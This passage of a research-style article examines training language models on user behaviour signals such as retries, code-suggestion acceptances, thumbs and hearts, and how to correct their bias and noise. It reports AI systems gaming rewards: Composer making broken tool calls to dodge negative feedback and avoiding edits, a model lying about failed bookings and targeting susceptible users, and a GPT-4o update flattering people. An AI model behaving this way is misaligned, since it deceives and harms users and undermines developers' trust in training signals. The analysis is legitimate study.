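This failure is weaker evidence against behavioural signals than it seems, because the reward models in the table learned from annotators' comparisons, and the paper never says that version 12 trained directly on users' behaviour. The paper cites the failure as a reason for caution with user signals, which is sensible because a noisier reward model should be easier to exploit. But it reports no live test with and without the two signals Meta kept, so their contribution to the results is unknown.

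In another test, Meta trained the same model separately on prompts from conversations with the latest version and on prompts from conversations with older versions. The recent prompts led to 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. People respond to the model they are using, so older logs contain fewer of the situations where the current model needs to improve.

### Accepting and rejecting code suggestions

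Code editors can collect fresher data because programmers respond to suggestions all day. The AI code editor Cursor has a Tab feature that suggests the programmer's next change. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training the model on these responses. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor can release a new version and collect the data for the next training step within two hours.

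The reward in their simplified example is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward on average by showing a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, and nothing otherwise. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on what the model might suggest next, but Cursor hasn't published that formula.

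The new model, which C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates to September 2025, made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before but had fewer to ignore. For example, if they had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept 32% of 79, which is still about 25, and ignore about 54 instead of 75.

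That is an improvement for anyone trying to concentrate, but it doesn't show that the suggestions themselves got better. Training rewarded this result, and a model could get it by dropping its lowest-confidence suggestions.

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has a similar feature, and GitHub published results for three versions released in 2025. The last column below multiplies the two changes, assuming that the acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown.

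| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Copilot's May and November releases look much like Cursor's, but GitHub trained the model differently. It first had the model imitate editing sessions recorded by volunteers inside the company, then used reinforcement learning with another language model as the grader. Users' acceptances helped GitHub decide which version to release but weren't used as the reward. So a product can make fewer, better-received suggestions without being trained on acceptances.

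GitHub tested nearly 30 candidate models over the summer, but none was good enough to replace the May release. Some users found the model too eager, while others asked for more suggestions, so a single acceptance threshold can't suit both groups.

### When is a suggestion rejected?

Users accept a suggestion explicitly by pressing Tab, but rejection is often inferred from their not pressing it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user does something else or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. Someone who likes a long suggestion but takes 11 seconds to read it would therefore count as having rejected it. This may not be rare, since programmers in the Copilot Arena study who chose the lower of two completions took a median of 9 seconds.

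The number of rejections also depends on how the editor displays suggestions. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by teams at Microsoft, reports that dismissals per user fell by 22.4% with the same model when the editor stopped repeating suggestions the user had ignored. In another test, dismissals fell by 10.1% with a new model and changes to the editor, but that result wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many measures.

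A developer who treats each dismissal as a judgement on the code would have counted many of those extra dismissals as evidence of a bad model. The report also points out that a correct edit can come at the wrong time. For example, a programmer halfway through a line may dismiss a fix for another function and make the same fix five minutes later.

As in 2025, these teams used a language model as the grader in training and used live behaviour to test the result. They tracked both how often people accepted text and how much of the accepted text stayed in the file. Fewer dismissals don't guarantee more useful code. In the comparison where dismissals fell by 10.1%, the amount of text kept also fell slightly, though the drop was not statistically significant.

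### Learning from what stays in the file

Accepting a suggestion takes one key press, and programmers often change or delete the code afterwards. The code that remains in the file some time later should be better evidence of what they wanted than the acceptance. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Echo* to train the code completion model at the Chinese company Tencent.

When the editor requests a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. It then tracks the text between them as the programmer accepts the suggestion, edits it or types something else. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system treats the text now there as what the model should have suggested. A language model trims this text to the part the programmer needed at the time of the request, and another check removes unsuitable examples.

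This method learns from ignored suggestions as well as accepted ones, since the programmer usually writes something in the gap either way. Tencent's log records what the programmer wrote in place of an ignored suggestion, while a log of acceptances shows only that the suggestion was unwanted.

The share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Dong and colleagues also report that the model improved for users outside the company and kept improving with more data. But they trimmed the training examples so that a programmer could check each one in seconds, and some of the gain may have come from people accepting short suggestions more readily. A higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model writes more of the programmer's code.

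The researchers overstate the case when they call the code that remains "irrefutable ground truth", because programmers leave bugs and unfinished code in place. The final code also reflects decisions they made after the suggestion appeared. A model trained to predict that code has to guess those decisions, just as a model trained on the edited email to the landlord would have to guess the deadline.

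Timing matters too. GitHub first trained its editing model on code changes that programmers had submitted for review. The model performed worse than an ordinary language model, tended to leave unfinished code alone, and often suggested nothing. Submitted changes show the final code, but not the order in which the programmer made the edits or the moments when no suggestion was needed. Tencent's method also learns from the final code, but it links each piece to the moment when the model had to make a suggestion.

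Another company, the coding-assistant maker Augment Code, found that recent edits can be more useful as input than as training labels. Dong (2024) wrote in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* that learning from programmers' behaviour improved the company's completions as much as doubling the size of the model. When Augment Code later compared its successive improvements, training on behaviour had added 1.3% to the model's win rate, while showing the model the programmer's latest edits had added 2.6%. The edits show what the programmer is doing now, which the model can't learn from training on other people's sessions.

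### When the model learns to avoid feedback

Cursor also trains Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a live test, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

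Composer's gains are small, and the report gives no margins of error. Some of the improvement may have come from shorter waits, since the new version also responded 10.3% faster. Speed alone can change users' behaviour. When Chai deliberately delayed its chatbot's replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

Composer often calls tools, for example to open a file or run a command. According to the report, Cursor originally discarded any example with a broken tool call, so the model never got a negative reward for one. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

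Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it got no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Some of those questions were useful, but the reward didn't discourage asking too many, and the share of responses containing edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

The Tab model's reward has the same feature, since showing nothing scores zero. This is an advantage for Tab, because a programmer who is typing hasn't asked for anything. But someone who gives Composer a task wants it done, so avoiding the work is a failure. Meta's thumbs-up model had the opposite problem, undervaluing clarifying questions. Whether a model learns to ask too much or too little depends on which of its actions receive a score.

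### What providers say they do

A company can disclose what data it collects without explaining how it trains on that data. In April 2026, GitHub began training on data from individual Copilot users unless they opt out. The data includes "outputs accepted or modified by you", along with the surrounding code, thumbs ratings and how users navigate their files. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, customers on the business and enterprise plans aren't affected. The logs will therefore provide little evidence of how people work in large companies, whose code and habits may differ from those of someone on a free plan.

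GitHub says that training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates in several programming languages, but it gives no figures. The policy also doesn't specify how GitHub uses acceptances and modifications in training. GitHub could train the model to imitate accepted code, treat a modified suggestion as the rejected response in a preference pair, or use the sessions only as realistic prompts and have a grader score the model's responses. The Microsoft teams' November 2026 report describes a grader, so permission to collect accepted code doesn't mean that GitHub uses acceptance as the reward.

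The same gap exists for chatbots. In 2023, ChatGPT asked users whether a regenerated answer was better or worse, so they could see that OpenAI was collecting comparisons. They couldn't see whether OpenAI trained on their replies, or what it did when they regenerated an answer and ignored the question. To understand how a company treats retries, readers of its policy would need to know whether it counts a retry as a rejection, what it does with retries after errors and refusals, and whether it tested the resulting model against one trained without retries. Chai answered the first question and ran a version of that test, but on a character chatbot. People who use a general assistant for homework or legal advice regenerate answers for different reasons, so Chai's numbers can't be applied to them.

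## How far can bias and noise be corrected?

The errors in a log of retries include both noise and bias. Noise is random error, so it averages out as data accumulates. Bias is error in a consistent direction, so more data only reinforces a model's wrong answer. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) point out in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* that averaging over many search clicks removes noise but not bias.

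Suppose people who carefully compare answers A and B prefer A 60% of the time. If random mistakes swap 20% of the labels, A still wins 56% of the recorded pairs, and with enough pairs a developer can tell that A is better. Now suppose there are no random mistakes, but 40% of users keep the newest answer without comparing, and B is always the newest. A then wins 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of the recorded pairs, and even with a million pairs the developer would wrongly conclude that B is better.

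If a coin toss decided which answer was newest, A would get half of those careless choices and win 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 56%, again. The users would be just as careless, but the random order would turn their bias into noise, which a developer can overcome by collecting more data.

### How much extra data does noise require?

Let p be the share of accurate labels that favour A, and ε the chance that a label has the wrong winner. A's share of the recorded labels is

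(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Noise therefore multiplies A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε. Random variation in a win rate falls with the square root of the number of pairs, so detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many pairs. The number of pairs needed therefore grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)².

| Labels that are right | Share of the lead that remains | Pairs needed, compared with perfect labels |
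|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.62 | 2.6 times |
| 68% | 0.36 | 7.7 times |
| 59% | 0.18 | 31 times |
| 55% | 0.10 | 100 times |

Preferences inferred from search clicks matched human judges 81% of the time. In the hypothetical example where few retries come from curiosity, preferences inferred from retries are correct 68% of the time. At that accuracy, a million retries are about as useful as 130,000 perfect labels. Chai's users regenerated about 14 million replies a day, so a large product could collect enough retries to make up for this much noise.

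Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for a version of DPO. Their result assumes that every pair has the same chance of a wrong label, regardless of content, and that this chance is below one half and known to the developer. It also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the language model is of a simplified kind, and that the training pairs cover the relevant range of answers. Real retries violate the assumption of an equal chance of error if, for example, people regenerate exciting scenes more often than dull ones.

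The harm from noise rises steeply as the share of wrong labels approaches 50%. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm at 50%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, so retry labels with 32% noise would be well above that range.

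### Do conflicting labels spoil a reward model?

Nie and colleagues tested this at Meta by having three annotators independently compare each pair of replies. They made three training sets: one with only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, one with every label, including conflicting ones, and one with a single randomly chosen label per pair. The table shows how often the resulting reward models picked the reply marked as better in new pairs.

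| Training labels | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy on unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All, including conflicts | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Single labels trained the model as well as labels on which all three annotators agreed. One reason may be that the single labels covered more pairs, since the unanimous set left out every disputed pair. If each annotator were independently right 80% of the time, all three would agree on only 52% of the pairs.

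The experiment supports training on noisy labels, because annotators who disagree make errors in different directions, but it can't show that training tolerates bias. If all three annotators favoured long replies, the unanimous labels in both the training and test data would too, and a model that had learned only this bias would score well. Retry logs contain many such shared tendencies, since every user sees the newest attempt by default and sees a second one only after asking for it.

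Noisy labels did more harm in testing than in training. Training raised the model's score by about 4 points when it was tested on unanimous labels, but by at most 1.2 points when it was tested on single labels. A developer who tests on noisy labels could therefore discard a useful model.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

Search engineers use the examination hypothesis to correct for position bias by dividing clicks by the chance that users saw the result. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) apply this correction to each click separately and call that chance the click's propensity.

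Suppose that in 1,000 searches everyone sees the top result and 300 people click it, while only 100 people see the eighth result and 40 click it. To correct for this, a click on the eighth result counts ten times as much as a click on the top one. The weighted totals are 300 for the top result and 400 for the eighth, so the eighth result is better.

The weights also magnify random variation in the clicks. The 40 clicks could easily have been 34 or 46, which would change the weighted total to 340 or 460. If only one user in a thousand saw a result, a single accidental click would count as a thousand. The usual remedy is clipping, which sets a minimum propensity. This makes the estimate steadier but lets some of the bias back in. With a minimum of 0.2, no click counts more than five times, but the eighth result's total drops to 200 and it falls behind the top one again.

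The correction works only if every relevant result has some chance of being seen, and if that chance depends only on things the developer can observe. Joachims and colleagues first tested it on simulated clicks, a third of which were on irrelevant results. A method that ignored position bias stopped improving as the data grew, while the weighted method approached the performance of a model trained on complete human judgements. But with little data, ignoring the bias worked better because the weights added too much variance.

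They then tested the method on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, the engine swapped the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. The researchers used the drop in an article's clicks at lower positions to estimate how much less often people looked there. They used these estimates to weight three weeks of ordinary clicks. When the engine merged the weighted and unweighted rankings into one list, users favoured the weighted one on 95 queries and the unweighted one on 60, with 102 ties.

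This method assigns propensities to positions, so it doesn't need repeated queries. That matters for chatbots, where almost every answer is unique.

### Why trust bias needs a different correction

Weighting makes up for clicks that are missing because people didn't look. Trust bias adds clicks on poor results that people did look at. Vardasbi and colleagues use a model that Agarwal and colleagues had proposed for this:

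P(click) = s × [g × r + m × (1 − r)]

Here s is the chance that a user looks at that position, and r is the chance that the result is relevant. A user who looks clicks a relevant result with probability g and an irrelevant one with probability m. Users trust results near the top more, which makes m larger there.

Suppose everyone looks at the top result and half look at a lower one. Users who see a relevant result click it 90% of the time in either position (g = 0.9). Users who see an irrelevant result click it 40% of the time at the top and 10% lower down (m = 0.4 and 0.1). If the top result has a 20% chance of being relevant and the lower one 50%, they get clicks in 50% and 25% of searches. Dividing by the chance of being seen gives 0.50 for both, even though the lower result is more likely to be relevant.

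The correct relevance comes from subtracting the mistaken clicks before dividing:

r = (click rate − s × m) / [s × (g − m)]

This gives (0.50 − 0.40)/0.50 = 0.2 for the top result and (0.25 − 0.05)/0.40 = 0.5 for the lower one. Vardasbi and colleagues prove that no set of propensity weights can remove trust bias, except in trivial cases. Their correction removes it, provided the developer knows how often users click irrelevant results in each position.

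### Why retries are harder to correct than clicks

Retries have one advantage over clicks. Attempts from the same model with the same settings come in random order, so people who regenerate out of curiosity and keep the second attempt add noise but not bias. This no longer holds if the product changes the model or settings for the second attempt.

The bias comes from any feature of the first answer that leads people to press regenerate but doesn't make the answer worse. Examples include the exciting scenes that MiniMax's users replayed and correct refusals of dangerous requests.

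Propensity weighting can't easily correct this bias. For a retry, the propensity would be the chance that the user compared the two attempts, but a second attempt exists only if the user asks for one. That choice depends on the user's mood, deadlines and standards, which the log doesn't contain. Some answers also have almost no chance of a retry, so there are few or no comparisons to weight.

The log also can't separate dislike from other motives. A 19% regeneration rate could mean that 19% of users disliked the reply and none were curious, but it fits equally well with 10% regenerating out of curiosity and 10% of the rest disliking the reply.

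*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* tries to jointly estimate how likely a user is to like an answer and how likely they are to copy an answer they like, using a separate network for each. Suppose the networks estimate 60% and 50% for an answer the user didn't copy. The chance that the user liked it anyway is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.6 × 0.5), or about 43%, so training treats the answer as 43% liked instead of disliked.

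The researchers tested this by simulating copying in three datasets of rated answers. On a safety dataset, their reward model explained 79% of the variation in the true preferences, compared with 55% when they treated every uncopied answer as bad. Plain propensity weighting was less dependable. On another dataset, it explained 6% of the variation, compared with 12% with no correction.

The paper proves that the method is unbiased if its estimates of who liked each answer and who would copy it are correct, but those estimates are hard to get. A log of copies can be used to estimate only the product of the two factors. Swapping the roles of the two networks that estimate them would leave the predicted copying rates unchanged, so other information is needed to determine which network measures liking. The method also assumes that people copy only what they like. The equivalent assumption for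 retries, that people regenerate only what they dislike, is false. *CausalRM* combines propensity weights with an allowance for wrong labels, which would suit retries better, but it also needs good estimates of the propensities and of how often labels are wrong.

### Showing a second answer at random

A developer can set the propensity instead of estimating it. For a random 1% of prompts, the product could show two answers whether or not the user wanted a second. Every prompt would then have the same chance of a comparison, regardless of the user's mood or standards. Google did something similar with Bard, which sometimes showed two drafts side by side. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* recommends targeted interventions in general, because data from ordinary use has inherent limits.

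The two answers should appear in random order. If 72% of choices were made by default, as the Copilot Arena results might imply, random order would turn those choices into noise. The measured lead would then be only 28% of the true lead, so the developer would need about 13 times as many choices to detect it as reliably.

Some users will ignore the second answer, and those who respond may not be typical. The developer should record who didn't respond and check whether they differ from those who did in what they ask for or how often they use the product. Showing two answers also takes more computation and interrupts people, so the developer has reason to do it rarely and use the results to check the much larger log of retries.

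### Removing and sorting retries

Better logging is enough to correct some errors. If the app logs whether each answer appeared on screen, the developer can drop retries that followed a failed load. Suppose these retries produce 15% of all pairs and their labels are right half the time, while labels overall are right 68% of the time. Dropping them raises accuracy to 71%, and the smaller dataset holds about 18% more information than the full one. It may also remove a bias against long answers, which take longer to arrive and so have more time to fail. Retries after those failures could train a reward model to penalize length.

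Asking for a reason could help more. After a retry, the product might offer buttons such as "wrong", "didn't load" and "wanted another version". In the invented example with little curiosity, 600 of 1,000 retries followed bad answers and 400 followed good ones. All 1,000 pairs are about as useful as 130 perfect labels. If users' answers identified the 600 exactly, those pairs would be about as useful as 216 perfect labels, because 80% of them have the right winner. Most people won't tap a button, but even a small sample would show which motives are common for each kind of request.

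Comparing each user's actions with their own usual behavior adjusts for differences between people. Suppose one user regenerates 40% of answers and another 2%. A regeneration by the second user is probably stronger evidence of a bad answer, because that user rarely presses the button for any other reason. Preference pairs already compare two answers for the same person, but the first user still supplies 20 times as many pairs if both receive the same number of answers. Capping each user's share of the pairs would limit this imbalance. Nie and colleagues similarly limited each character to at most 3% of the conversations.

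This comparison doesn't help when one person's reasons vary, for example if they regenerate homework answers because the answers are wrong but regenerate stories for fun.

Another approach is to keep only choices that go against the default. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Clicks to Preference*, tried this with a ByteDance chatbot that suggests three questions the user might ask next. People tended to click the first suggestion, so the researchers kept only clicks on the second or third and treated an earlier suggestion in the list as the rejected option. Their full system raised the click-through rate by 34%, but it included several other changes, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

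For retries, the equivalent would be to keep only the scarce but more reliable cases in which the user returned to an earlier attempt.

### Training methods that expect wrong labels

Developers can also change the training loss. Let L(w,l) be the DPO loss when w is the marked winner and l the loser. Conservative DPO mixes in some of the loss for the opposite order:

(1 − ε)L(w,l) + εL(l,w)

With ε = 0.32, training stops raising the probability the model assigns to the marked winner being better once it reaches 68%. This keeps the model from becoming certain about labels that may be wrong, but it also limits its confidence in the correct ones.

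Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the opposite loss instead:

[(1 − ε)L(w,l) − εL(l,w)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why, write L₊ for the loss with the true order and L₋ for the loss with the order reversed. A label is correct with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε, so the top of the fraction averages

(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L₊ − εL₋] + ε[(1 − ε)L₋ − εL₊] = (1 − 2ε)L₊

Dividing by 1 − 2ε makes the expected loss equal to the loss that perfect labels would give. A single wrong label does more harm than under ordinary DPO, but the errors cancel out over many pairs.

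In one test, the researchers trained a small model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels swapped at random. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 out of 1 and conservative DPO 0.83, while their robust version of DPO scored 0.99, matching DPO trained on the correct labels. At that noise level, 10,000 pairs are about as useful as 400 correctly labelled ones, which was evidently enough for such an easy task.

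These corrections assume that the errors are random. Suppose the better answer is the short one in half of a log's pairs and the long one in the other half. If 10% of the labels are wrong in the first group and 60% in the second, the average error rate is 35%. A robust loss set to 35% would still train the model towards the worse answer in the second group, because most of that group's labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a wrong label vary from pair to pair, which is more realistic, but the method then has to work out which labels are doubtful.

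Choosing ε is difficult too. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it on held-out data, but held-out retries contain the same biases as the training data. Errors can also be deliberate, for example if a group of users regenerates good answers to steer the next model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) limits the damage from a fixed number of labels flipped this way, but its guarantees apply only to a simplified kind of model.

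### Interpreting each action in context

A language model can read the whole session and judge what each action meant, instead of applying one rule to all of them. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* for the AI-written overviews above search results. If someone reads a linked page for a long time, the overview may have failed to answer the question, or it may have made them curious about a related topic. The right interpretation depends on the question, the overview and the page.

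The researchers used 6,589 searches from a commercial search engine that asked users to rate the overview from 1 to 5. Their model labels each action as a good sign, a bad sign or neither, then predicts the rating. During training, the researchers rewarded it for predicting close to the user's rating and for interpreting the most influential actions the same way a larger language model had. They used only the interpretations that had led the larger model to the user's actual rating.

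| Method | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule based on clicks and reworded queries | 0.18 |
| Fixed rule based on viewing time | 0.29 |
| Best method using only the query and overview | 0.37 |
| Best conventional model using behaviour | 0.41 |
| Interpreting each action in context | 0.46 |

Context clearly helped, and the fixed rules did worse than reading the overview and ignoring behaviour. But a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings, and people who answer a pop-up may not be typical.

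The same approach could sort retries into complaints, curiosity and technical failures, but the study didn't include any retries. Language models also have their own biases, such as favouring an answer because of where it appears, so a developer would have to check the models' interpretations against what users say.

### Checking the labels against people's judgements

An audit measures how often a labelling rule is right. The developer takes a random sample of retries and asks people which attempt was better, without telling them which came first. About 930 pairs are enough to estimate an accuracy near 68% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Doing this separately for ten kinds of request, with the same precision for each, takes about 9,300 pairs.

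The users who made the requests are the best judges, because they know what they wanted. Outside reviewers are easier to recruit but make their own mistakes. If reviewers are right 90% of the time and the rule 68%, and their errors are independent, they will agree on only 64% of pairs, which understates the rule's accuracy. The developer can correct for this if they know the reviewers' accuracy, or use several reviewers per pair, as Nie and colleagues did.

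Overall accuracy can hide a bias. A rule might be right 75% of the time but nearly always wrong when the better answer is the longer one. The developer should compare accuracy across long and short answers, refusals, clarifying questions and types of request. Where the rule is right less than half the time, more data will make the model worse, so the developer should remove those pairs.

### What has anyone tested on retries?

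Most of these corrections come from work on other kinds of feedback.

| Correction | Where it has been tried | Evidence on retries |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting more data | Chai's character chat app | Gains in conversation length grew from 8.6% to 20.6% with eight times the data |
| Filtering out unsuitable retries | MiniMax's apps, using retries from paid annotators | In use, but without published figures |
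| Propensity weighting | Clicks on a live search engine | None |
| Correcting for trust bias | Partly simulated search clicks | None |
| Estimating liking and copying together | Simulated copying | None |
| Keeping choices against the default | ByteDance's suggested questions | None |
| Noise-tolerant DPO | Preference data, including randomly swapped labels | None |
| Interpreting actions in context | AI overviews in search | None |
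| Random second answers, one-tap reasons, comparison within users | Proposals for retry data | None |

Chai's result is consistent with retry labels being noisy but informative. However, it can't show whether bias remained, because the company measured success by how long people talked.

A company with a large chatbot could test corrections directly and fairly easily. It could train one reward model on raw retry data and another on retry data corrected for bias and noise, then check which more often picks the answer users preferred in a random sample of side-by-side comparisons. If the model trained on corrected data did no better, the company could drop the correction and spend the money on more comparisons.

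## What does a model learn when it is optimised for user behaviour?

Even if a developer removes every misleading retry from the log and keeps only those from users who disliked the answer, training on them can still go wrong. The model learns to write answers that people don't regenerate, and not all of those answers are good.

Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers contain an error, users notice half of those errors, and they regenerate 30% of the answers in which they notice one. The retry rate is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3%. A new model that makes half as many errors would lower it to 1.5%. A model that makes as many errors as the original, but whose answers sound so confident that users notice only a quarter of the errors, would also lower it to 1.5%. Users would miss errors in 5% of the more accurate model's answers and 15% of the more confident-sounding model's.

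Chai trained on retries but measured only engagement, so most of the evidence on what such a model learns comes from other signals.

| How a model could get fewer retries | Closest observation |
|---|---|
| Giving better answers | Retries fell at Chai, which didn't measure accuracy |
| Sounding sure | Training on annotators' judgements produced models that misled the annotators |
| Hiding errors | A booking assistant lied to simulated users about failed bookings |
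| Flattering the user | A ChatGPT update, trained partly on thumbs ratings, flattered users |
| Giving safe answers that nobody bothers to reject | Cursor's Composer asked questions to put off risky edits |

For retries themselves, everything below the first row is an inference.

### Replies that provoke and replies that please

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang et al., 2023) reports an early test on conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public research chatbot. The researchers used several rules to label the bot's messages as good or bad based on what the person did next, and trained a separate classifier on each rule's labels. The chatbot then generated 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked one. Crowdworkers compared the picked replies with the chatbot's ordinary ones, and GPT-3.5 checked the replies for bad behaviour. The lead in the table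 is the percentage of comparisons the picked replies won minus the percentage they lost.

| A message was good if the user's next message | Lead | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ordinary chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| existed at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| had at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| was positive and had at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
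| was joyful and had at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that drew long responses led to the biggest improvement as judged by crowdworkers, but also to more unfriendly replies. Choosing replies that drew any response at all led to the most controversial replies and no improvement. The researchers suggest that the chatbot was provoking people into answering. Rewarding joy halved the controversial replies, but the researchers point out that it could also steer the chatbot away from serious subjects such as social injustice.

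The percentages move in steps of half a point, which suggests that each row is based on about 200 replies. If so, unfriendly replies rose from 18 to 25, which could easily be chance, while controversial replies fell from 34 to 17, which probably isn't. BlenderBot 3 was also far weaker than current chatbots, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that similar-looking signals changed its behaviour in opposite directions.

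In 2025, Han and colleagues trained a chat model using the predicted chance that a response would get a heart emoji as a reward. They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety, and tested two versions with different weights on the heart reward on Meta AI's users. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Change from the version without the heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
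|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" (0.72% before) | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the model learned to say goodbye. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time. Both versions of the model also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Other researchers at Meta later found a similar bias towards the ends of conversations in thumbs-up feedback.

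Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million messages. The paper's introduction describes the gain as "maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score.

The heart predictor worked well. Across ten earlier models, none of them trained on hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave. When the researchers trained a model on it, users gave more hearts. But hearts were a poor measure of answer quality, and a more accurate predictor of hearts wouldn't have fixed that.

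One remedy is to predict several user behaviours instead of one. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) does this over several lengths of time, building on the heart study. If hearts rise while another behaviour worsens, the developer can see this and penalise the behaviour that worsened. This only helps with harms that show up in one of the chosen behaviours.

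### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

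The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But the company also changed how the model handled memory and newer data, among other things. It believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". OpenAI therefore considers thumbs ratings a likely contributor, but doesn't say how much of the change they caused. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter OpenAI statement, says more bluntly that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

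Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They also blame user approval, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

OpenAI's checks failed for a related reason. Its live test on a small group of users went well, and four employees told the reporters that people preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it sided with the users. A live test that measures approval can't detect that a model has become too good at winning approval. Chai's and Meta's live tests, which measured engagement and hearts, have the same limitation.

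The episode concerns explicit ratings, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention retries. Nobody has measured whether flattery also reduces retries, but it plausibly could, since a user who has just read that their business plan is brilliant has little reason to ask for another response.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a model's release, even when live tests look good, but it didn't abandon user feedback. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, summarising a later Wall Street Journal report, says chief executive Sam Altman called for "better use of user signals". Futurism expects this to increase sycophancy, but the phrase could equally mean correcting for sycophancy.

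### Finding the users who can be misled

The GPT-4o update flattered people in general. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed with simulated users that a model can also learn to treat users differently from one another. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs up and down from other language models playing the users. They used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. After each round, the new model talked to more simulated users and the researchers trained it again.

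In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs down if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. A real user who believed the lie would have no reason to press regenerate.

In another setting, simulated users described a temptation, such as drug use, to a chatbot acting as a therapist, and some of them rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Treating the two groups differently earns the most reward, because giving everyone the same kind of response loses approval from one of the groups.

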